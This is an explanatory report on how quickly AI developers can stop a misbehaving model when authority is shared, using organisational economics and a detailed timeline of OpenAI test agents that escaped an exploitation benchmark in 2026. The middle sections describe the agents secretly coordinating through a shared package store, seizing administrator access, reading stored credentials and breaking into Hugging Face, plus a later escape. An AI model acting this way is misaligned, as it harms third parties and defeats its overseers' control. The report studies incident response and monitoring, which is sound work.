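# How quickly AI developers can halt or change a model when authority is shared

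## What halting an AI system involves and where the time goes

AI developers sometimes have to stop a model that is already running. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) may have accessed a computer without permission, or users may have found a way to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot. In a large company, several groups have a claim to order the stop: the researchers who run the model, the security staff, the product team, the executives, and sometimes a board committee or an outside partner. How they divide that authority affects how long the model keeps running.

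To stop a model, an engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning has to know what the alert means, whether ordinary testing could explain it, and which jobs and copies of the model it concerns. She also needs a working control and her employer's permission to use it on her own judgement. If she lacks that permission, someone with the power to stop the model must answer the phone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed incident response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers settle all this in a written plan, including who takes over when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

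The field still needs to develop such plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, ranks playbooks for AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness. More than 20 people from industry, government and research helped to set the rankings, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the shutdown proposals before California and Congress in November 2026, none of them yet law, assume that someone can recognise the emergency and act on it.

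### Four settings, three responses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Research includes both training and internal testing. During training, the developer's computers are still changing the model, so a stop delays an expensive run. In internal testing, staff give the model tasks to find out what it can do, and stopping it loses the test result. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment the public uses it.

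OpenAI says in Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that its research jobs are decentralised and change often, while its public service is more centralised and already has systems for taking a model down. A developer might therefore withdraw a product quickly but still struggle to find every research job that uses the same model.

A developer can respond with a halt, a rollback or a modification. A halt ends the model's activity completely. A rollback replaces a deployed model or configuration with an earlier version. A modification leaves the model running but changes or restricts it. Most of the responses that O'Brien and colleagues list are modifications, such as banning certain users, capping the number of prompts per hour, filtering outputs, removing tools and forbidding high-stakes uses. The most drastic response they list is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the product to cutting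 the power to part of a data centre.

Developers can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has a fix. A rollback works only if the older model lacks the fault. If nobody can tell whether it does, under the framework the developer can withdraw earlier versions too. None of these measures works once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer doesn't control the copies.

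### The right to stop and the knowledge to use it

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision, such as ending a training run, without asking anyone else. Stop authority is the decision right to halt or restrict a system. Someone can have the technical access to stop a system without having stop authority. For example, an engineer may be able to kill a job but expect a reprimand for doing so.

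Economists have useful tools for describing who holds such rights. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split the decision process of an organisation into four steps. Initiation is the making of proposals. Ratification is the choice of which proposals go ahead. Implementation carries them out, and monitoring measures how the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly. For a halt, a test engineer might initiate by asking for an evaluation to end, the head of research ratify, an infrastructure team implement, and a safety committee review afterwards how everyone did. (AI developers mostly use "monitoring" for software that watches a model, which is a different thing.)

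The same people usually initiate and implement a decision. Fama and Jensen argued that when those people do not bear its financial consequences, organisations survive by having others ratify and monitor it. This protects owners from managers with extravagant plans. In an emergency stop, however, the person who sees the trouble would have to wait for someone else to approve the halt. The theory also gives a reason to keep that wait short. Some knowledge, such as the contents of several thousand lines of an agent's logs, is hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen expected organisations to avoid that difficulty by letting the people who hold such knowledge initiate and implement decisions. Their argument concerns which organisations survive competition, so it provides terms for describing a halt but no evidence about its speed.

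The person with the right to decide may not be the one who decides in fact. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at the outset. By spending effort, the superior learns the values with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. If she learns them, she picks her own favourite. If she does not and he does, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blind could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

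$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$

where $B$ is the profit from her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that profit she can expect from his favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term is his real authority: with probability $(1-E)e$ he knows, she does not, and he gets his way although the right to decide is hers. An overloaded superior has a lower $E$. In a version where she can investigate only after his proposal arrives, Aghion and Tirole showed that she is more likely to rubber-stamp it the more urgent the decision.

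Aghion and Tirole's model describes the three o'clock call fairly well. An executive with formal authority to stop the system and ten minutes to think will mostly do what the engineer on the phone suggests, whether that is stopping the system or leaving it running because the alarm looks false. In the model, if neither party knows anything, no project goes ahead and nobody loses. A halt is worse in this respect because an AI system already in operation keeps running when nobody knows enough to act.

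The model also bears on whether a subordinate tells his superior what he knows. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of his own benefit that the subordinate can expect when the superior chooses. He gains from helping her become informed only if $\beta > e$; otherwise he does better to keep quiet and hope to get his own way. On this account, a researcher who expects a manager to stop an experiment on thin evidence has a reason not to mention an odd log entry. When the two want much the same thing, the effect can reverse, and being subordinate encourages people to report. All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole conceded that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find.

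### Three ways to spread authority

"Distributed authority" means that several people, teams or bodies have the right to make decisions about the same system. It takes three forms, which affect a halt quite differently.

With distributed decision rights, several people can each act alone. O'Brien and colleagues use the usual example, the Andon cord on Toyota's production line, which any operator may pull to pause production. OpenAI's research systems work somewhat like this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that researchers own and run the code for their jobs, but another person or a monitoring program can cut off a job's access to the model from a central service.

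Shared governance means that several bodies must be consulted or must agree before a decision takes effect. A university often needs the support of both its faculty and its administrators to open a new degree. Fama and Jensen used research universities as an example of organisations where both groups hold knowledge that is hard to transfer, which is a reasonable argument for consulting both.

Clinical trials mix these two forms. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial over a worrying illness in a participant. After a pause, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

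Protected research autonomy is researchers' recognised freedom to choose and run their work without approval from managers or product teams, as a tenured professor does when she picks her next project. This freedom covers starting work and need not include a right to continue it. People can easily assume that it does, and then a request to stop an experiment sounds like an attack on the freedom to start it.

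### The six intervals

Time to halt runs from the first harmful or unauthorised act to the confirmed end of all related activity. It is the sum of the time spent on detecting, recognising, escalating, deciding, executing and verifying:

$T = t_{det} + t_{rec} + t_{esc} + t_{dec} + t_{exe} + t_{ver}$

Detection ends when a person or program first registers a sign of trouble. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity, which may be well after the activity took place. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. There is no upper limit on how long detection could take for an uncovered run.

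Recognising means working out what the sign indicates. O'Brien and colleagues sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", such as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). A developer that has its own models practise break-ins will find it hard to tell a real one from an exercise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI did not seem to know that the agents had built a message board to work together.

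Escalating means informing someone with the authority to halt the system. In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, the report might go from an analyst to the director of a security operations centre (a security team that typically works around the clock) and then to the chief information security officer. Each must be reachable, and each hears a shorter version of the evidence than the one before. Deciding is the time that person or group then takes to choose a response.

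Executing the halt has received the most publicity. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central service for research jobs, which its *Control Room* describes as halting model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the machines that run the model check it before they produce more output. Once someone marks the job as stopped, the machines refuse its requests. The 35 seconds come from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions so that the service doesn't have to answer every check afresh. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds are counted only from when the instruction reaches Control Room. The figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL notes that the company has disclosed no independent test results.

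Execution is not always so quick, even when staff know what to fix. In December 2024, a new telemetry service (software that collects measurements) overwhelmed the systems that coordinate OpenAI's computing clusters. No model had misbehaved. According to the company's incident report, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, staff identified the problem within minutes, but services were degraded or unavailable from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Control Room's designers have planned for one such failure by making the service block all model output in research if it goes down.

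People forget the time it takes to verify that a halt worked. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check. Control Room requires a similar check, because the research code can keep running after it loses access to the model.

### A weekend in hours

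In an invented case, an agent in a coding test starts to use a password that nobody gave it at 6 p.m. on a Friday. An alert fires at 8 p.m., but the engineer on duty assumes the behavior is part of the test. At 8 a.m. on Monday, a colleague reads the logs and sees that the password opens a real customer's server. The research director hears about it at 11 a.m. and consults the product and legal teams until 5 p.m. Her engineers stop the jobs by 5:30 p.m. and confirm at 10 p.m. that no copy or leftover script is still active. The last column shows the same case with an engineer who understands the alert within an hour.

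| Interval | Hours, as it happened | Hours, with quick recognition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting | 2 | 2 |
| Recognising | 60 | 1 |
| Escalating | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding | 6 | 6 |
| Executing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Verifying | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 76 | 17 |

If the company reforms its procedures and halves the time the director needs to decide, the total falls from 76 hours to 73, or about 4%. Halving the time to recognise the problem would cut the total to 46 hours. In the quicker case, halving the decision time saves 3 hours out of 17, or about 18%. These figures assume that each step waits for the one before, which is not always true in real incidents. They also treat every hour as equally harmful, although an agent may do the most harm in the first.

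There are good reasons to expect shared authority to slow a halt. Every body that must agree has to hear the evidence, and knowledge that is hard to pass on has to reach each of them. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors with conflicting interests may be more likely to veto, although the conflict can also push each of them to become better informed. The Andon cord supports the opposite expectation, since it lets whoever sees a defect first stop the line. Aghion and Tirole's model also gives this view some support, because subordinates whom nobody can overrule have more reason to find out what is going on.

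The two expectations mostly concern different arrangements. Requiring agreement lengthens escalating and deciding. In the weekend case, waiting three more hours for a second signature would have added about 4% to the total time. Allowing someone to act alone can remove both steps, and can also let them act before they have finished recognising the problem. If the engineer on duty had been free to pause the test on suspicion alone, and had done so on Friday evening, the total would have been about 7 hours. If she always acted on suspicion, though, she would also have paused the test on every Friday when the alert was a false alarm.

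## How OpenAI came to halt its agents in July 2026

On Saturday, June 27, 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI faced much the same choice as the engineer in the weekend example. A security tool had flagged unusual network activity, which the staff traced to a test in which agents were supposed to be hacking. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in new runs of that test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19 and shut down one last copy of a related model on July 29.

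Almost everything known about who decided what comes from OpenAI. On August 26, it published a 37-page technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report covers what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded.

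The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI runs it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure a model's full capabilities. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages and found that they could leave notes for one another there. OpenAI calls this the message board. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and the company never meant to release.

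### What staff saw before the breach

Agents were leaving notes for one another during training by May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI hasn't named the team or said what the team made of this, or whether it told anyone. The team may have taken it for ordinary cheating, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem in training that it constantly patches.

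The responders on June 27 got further. They linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI says the on-call staff still "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but gives no reason.

OpenAI doesn't say whom the on-call staff "advised", or whether that person could have stopped the run anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the staff as "determining" that no stop was needed. If Axios is right, they had the authority to stop the run and chose not to use it. If they only advised, someone else had that authority and either followed their advice or perhaps never considered the question. In both cases, the on-call staff seem to have had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

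Agents had gained administrator control of the package store on June 26 and created accounts for themselves. Responders also seem to have missed these accounts at first, since OpenAI doesn't mention them finding one before July 5.

By then the agents had used the store so heavily that it had crashed, late on July 4. Responders, who took the problem to be a software fault, opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 the next morning, about five and a half hours after the incident was opened. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders overseeing the response didn't know the board existed or see why it mattered that agents were communicating.

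OpenAI had paused some evaluations during the repair. On July 7 it approved a restart, though neither OpenAI nor METR names who approved it. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 00:06 on July 8, about three hours later, the repair had failed and agents were back on the internet.

### From the breach to the last shutdown

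Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The incident ended without any action by OpenAI's incident responders. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the ones that were coordinating the others. METR couldn't establish why and suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, so the company's records support these dates.

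When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it still did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that led to the halt came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 (5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco). It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still attacking. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created another administrator account.

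At that point nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the timeline from a conference talk by OpenAI. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. By the end of that day OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and on July 21 it told the public.

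OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It says that by July 23 all work involving the model family was "reported shut down" and that it had locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) on the main model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) that was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on July 25 if all the work had ended by July 23, though the later order may have covered the derived models.

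The table matches these events to the six intervals. The last column gives the days since the event in the row above, counting from July 11 for the breach.

| Date (2026) | Event | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|---:|
| About May 26 | Internal team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | Detecting | – |
| June 27 | On-call staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and advise against a stop | Recognising, deciding | 32 |
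| July 5 | Responders open a security incident and take the package store offline | Recognising, executing (on the store only) | 8 |
| July 7 | Evaluations resume | None (restart) | 2 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Detecting (no alert yet) | 4 |
| July 19 | Alert at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | Detecting to executing | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and blocks new runs | Recognising, executing | 1 |
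| July 23 | Staff report the model family shut down | Executing | 3 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model | Executing | 2 |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | Verifying, executing | 4 |

How long OpenAI took to halt its agents depends on where the count begins. The July 19 alert came 22 days after the June 27 advice and 10 days before the last shutdown, on July 29. Counting from the first note on the message board, on May 12, the halt took 78 days. That count may be unfair to OpenAI, since the May activity happened in different runs from the July attack. Counting from the first day of the Hugging Face breach gives 18 days. Either figure could be too low, because OpenAI doesn't say that anyone confirmed on July 29 that nothing else was running.

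### What went wrong at each step

A faster stop on July 19 would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the attack six days earlier. It would have shortened the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by up to five and a half hours. Someone could have prevented the breach only by acting on what staff already knew in May, June or early July, or by noticing the agents between July 8 and July 11.

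The people involved failed several times to recognise the significance of what they knew. The May team knew about the message board. The June responders also knew that agents were using it to move through the network. The July responders knew that someone or something had taken over the package store. OpenAI says that nobody yet understood what this implied for containing the agents, and that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. ExploitGym made the problem harder to recognise, because it's natural to treat a hacking alarm set off by a hacking test as what O'Brien and colleagues call a benign positive. OpenAI hasn't said that the June responders reasoned this way, but it would explain their advice.

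The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also all fell on weekends, and July 5 was the day after a public holiday. This could be a coincidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty or how experienced they were.

The clearest failure was in escalation. The responders knew on June 27 that agents had built a message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know. OpenAI hasn't explained why. Perhaps nobody reported it, in which case staff need a duty to report. Or perhaps somebody reported it in a line such as "agents writing odd files to the package store" and the leaders didn't see why it mattered, in which case they need to hear from somebody who understands how agents behave.

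The advice of June 27 and the approval to restart by July 7 allowed the test to continue. OpenAI does not describe a long debate or a wait for a signature before either decision, so the problem seems to have been what was decided more than how quickly. The restart looks reasonable if the person who approved it believed that a software flaw had been found and fixed, but much worse if that person knew that agents had been cooperating to get around their restrictions, because fixing one flaw would not stop them from cooperating.

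Responders may have acted quickly on July 19 once they had decided what to do, since the five and a half hours include the time it took to work out what the alert meant. But it then took ten days to find everything else that was running, partly because a stop aimed at the main research model would have missed some of the agents. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI needed a tool that could find all runs of a given test or model family across the company and end them together. In August it said it was still developing one, and it did not announce Control Room, its 35-second service, until November.

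### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI had already used such monitors on many training runs but not on these evaluations.

This is the company's retrospective estimate, and METR did not check it. OpenAI also says that while reviewing old runs, it improved its monitor's ability to detect the behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on an incident it had been improved to detect. The company doesn't say how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged, and responders who get frequent false alarms are less likely to treat the next alert as urgent.

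If the estimate is right, a day's warning would have been enough had staff responded as they did on July 19, when they began stopping runs within six hours. It wouldn't have helped if they had let the run continue, as they did on June 27 despite having an alert and a fairly good explanation of it. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which suggests that it doesn't expect better detection to be enough by itself.

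### Did divided authority cause the delay?

The early signals reached only particular people at OpenAI, one team in late May and the staff on call on June 27. Many outsiders have nonetheless concluded that the company knew and did nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates OpenAI's knowledge to late May. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, accused OpenAI of continuing the tests although it was aware of the agents' "rogue behavior", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports.

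The way OpenAI had divided authority may be to blame. Several groups dealt with the same agents, but none had both full information and a clear duty to act on it. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity and approving its return, which suggests that not everyone understood those rights before.

Still, the inference that divided authority caused the delay is weaker than it looks. If it had, we would expect to find someone who wanted to stop the test and couldn't, or who lost days waiting for another team to agree. OpenAI describes no such person, though it might have left them out. People at OpenAI also seem to have been able to act quickly when they thought the matter was serious. They took the package store offline on the day responders found the compromise, and on July 19 they began stopping runs before they knew that another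 company had been harmed.

The published record does show that information failed to reach the people responsible. Divided knowledge and divided authority often go together, because a team that runs its own systems also gets its own alerts and keeps its own notes, but either can occur without the other. If one executive had held every relevant decision right on July 5 but had been told only that agents had exploited a flaw in a package store, she would probably have done what the actual leaders did. Somebody might have objected to the restart, even with authority just as divided, if the June responders had sent their findings to everyone working on cyber evaluations.

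A rule that only named the person with authority to order a stop would probably not have led to one on June 27, because the staff who looked at the alert thought no stop was needed. A rule that listed the behaviour requiring escalation might have been more effective. The triggers that OpenAI is now drafting include unauthorised coordination between agents, which the June responders had found. But OpenAI is writing its list after watching its agents coordinate. People drafting one in early June would have had to anticipate that behaviour, and the staff on call would have had to apply the rule to a test that was supposed to involve hacking.

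It is also uncertain whether a stop on June 27 would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations about a week later for roughly two days, and the agents were back online within hours of the restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if someone had used the time to ask why agents meant to work alone were messaging each other.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and says in the shorter account, published the same day, that they "should have". A few internal records would be more informative than either phrase because they would show who received the advice on June 27 and could have overruled it, what the May team did with its observation, and what the person who approved the restart had been told.

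### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood did not see those records. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the same dates. METR's full report gives a formal scope of June 26 to July 13 but adds that virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

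The difference hardly matters for the decisions described here. The May observation falls outside both periods. The advice of June 27 and the response of July 5 fall inside the longer one, but the seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on were all about the agents, their instructions and the test. How well OpenAI investigated was explicitly out of scope. METR also hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't try to confirm it. The independent review therefore didn't cover the earlier decisions, and OpenAI's account of them remains unchecked. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working with the company's lawyers, not as an independent reviewer.

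METR took no payment for the review but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the review, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, gets after an accident. An investigator with that access could have asked for the on-call log of June 27.

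On September 9, Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity by October 1. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called the decision to continue testing "reckless". ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate queries from lawmakers of both parties. If OpenAI's answers become public, they could show who had the right to stop the run in June.

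California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish report, says the attorney general also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. That argument is mainly about the decision to start the test, so the state could win on it without the court deciding why the halt took so long.

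IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 times it had lost control of agents in testing, 27 of which it had made public. The state's complaint alleges that in one of them, on September 20, an agent escaped its test environment after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If this one is true, detection had become much faster by September, and nearly all of the remaining delay came between detection and human intervention.

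## Who has the authority to stop a model at the main AI developers

OpenAI says its monitoring flagged the September 20 escape within 15 minutes and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If California is also right that the run went on for another two hours, somebody was probably looking at the problem for much of that time. That person may have lacked the authority to end the run, or had it but wanted to be sure first.

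Anyone judging a developer's arrangements can start by asking who can block a launch, who can halt a model that people already use, who can end a training or test run, and who can approve a restart. Different people may hold each of these powers at the same company, so knowing who can block a launch doesn't establish who holds the others.

Most of the public information about who can stop a model is in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies wrote many of these after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the frameworks focus on whether a model is safe enough to release.

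### OpenAI

Three bodies at OpenAI take part in launch decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management, which the framework calls "Leadership", can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions. The committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to a February 2025 update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

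The advisory group has less formal power than its place in the process suggests. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one provision that lets management decide without the group's participation and another that lets the board reverse a decision. So management and the board can each block a launch, while the group can only advise against it. The group may still have considerable real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because its members see the test results first and a busy chief executive may follow their advice.

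The people in these roles change. A spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said that OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, an engineer with an urgent alert needs a current list of names, which a framework from April 2025 can't provide.

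OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. According to the framework, the company has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and "response teams" that investigate and, if necessary, act to contain the problem. The framework doesn't identify these teams or explain whether they can halt a model without anyone else's approval, though the internal plans may well do so.

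Having two plans could cause delay. In July, OpenAI's agents were evading the company's restrictions and breaking into computers at the same time, so either plan could have applied. If the plans give different teams the authority to stop a model, responders might have to agree on the kind of incident before anyone can act.

The table gives OpenAI's published answers to the four questions.

| Question | OpenAI's written answer | Where |
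|---|---|---|
| Who can block a launch? | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board's committee can delay a release and the board can reverse a decision | Preparedness Framework (2025) and the February 2025 update |
| Who can halt a model already in use? | "Response teams", not identified | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
| Who can end a training or test run? | Not stated | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
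| Who can approve a restart? | Not stated | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |

The two blanks are partly due to the framework's scope. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and only some risks from models in internal use. It may not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack.

Someone at OpenAI clearly can stop training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. These were company-wide pauses after incidents that staff already knew about, so they don't show whether a responder can end a single suspicious run on a weekend.

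OpenAI has promised to clarify who has the authority to decide on pauses. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on launches. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. The two officers share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The trust receives a deployment decision and the safety evidence behind it before Anthropic goes ahead. This gives the trust time to object but does not in itself give it the right to block the launch.

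Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, so the arrangement may have changed. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, but Anthropic's executives could still have the authority to order a pause.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that had a part in its decisions, including an AGI Safety Council (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In September 2025, the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Its staff may know which body that is, but outsiders can't tell from the document whom to hold responsible.

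Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies and found that executives usually had final authority, often with considerable discretion for the chief executive. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, described a board committee with a substantial role in risk decisions. Microsoft placed its framework under its ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit.

### How the written rules score

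SaferAI, a French non-profit, carried out this evaluation and published it in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks available that October against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each criterion one of seven scores, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

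Four of the criteria relate to who can stop a model. The table shows six of the companies' scores from a 2026 revision of the evaluation, and the medians for all twelve.

| Company | Named owner for each risk | Protocol for launch decisions | Escalation procedure for incidents | Policy for putting development on hold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
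| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Median of twelve | 10% | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |

The typical company explained how it decides on a launch much better than it explained whom to call when something goes wrong. Microsoft was the most striking case, with the highest score of the twelve for naming who is responsible for each risk and 0% for escalation. Only xAI and NVIDIA did better on incidents than on launches. None of the 65 criteria covered who can authorize a restart.

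These grades assess companies' published documents, so Microsoft may have staff on call at night despite its 0%. A company with excellent internal procedures will score badly if its public framework is short, and a company will score well for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) despite having committed to share its evaluation results. They also graded only whether a process existed on paper, not how good it was.

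A developer may also describe its emergency procedures outside its framework. OpenAI described its two incident plans in a document published after the evaluation's cut-off date. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues didn't grade because they considered the older policy more comprehensive.

Small differences in the table shouldn't count for much. Between the first version of the evaluation and the revision, xAI's score for risk ownership fell from 75% to 25%, and OpenAI's for escalation fell from 50% to 25%, apparently without any change in the documents. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. These problems matter less for the gap between launches and incidents, which is large and appears at most of the companies.

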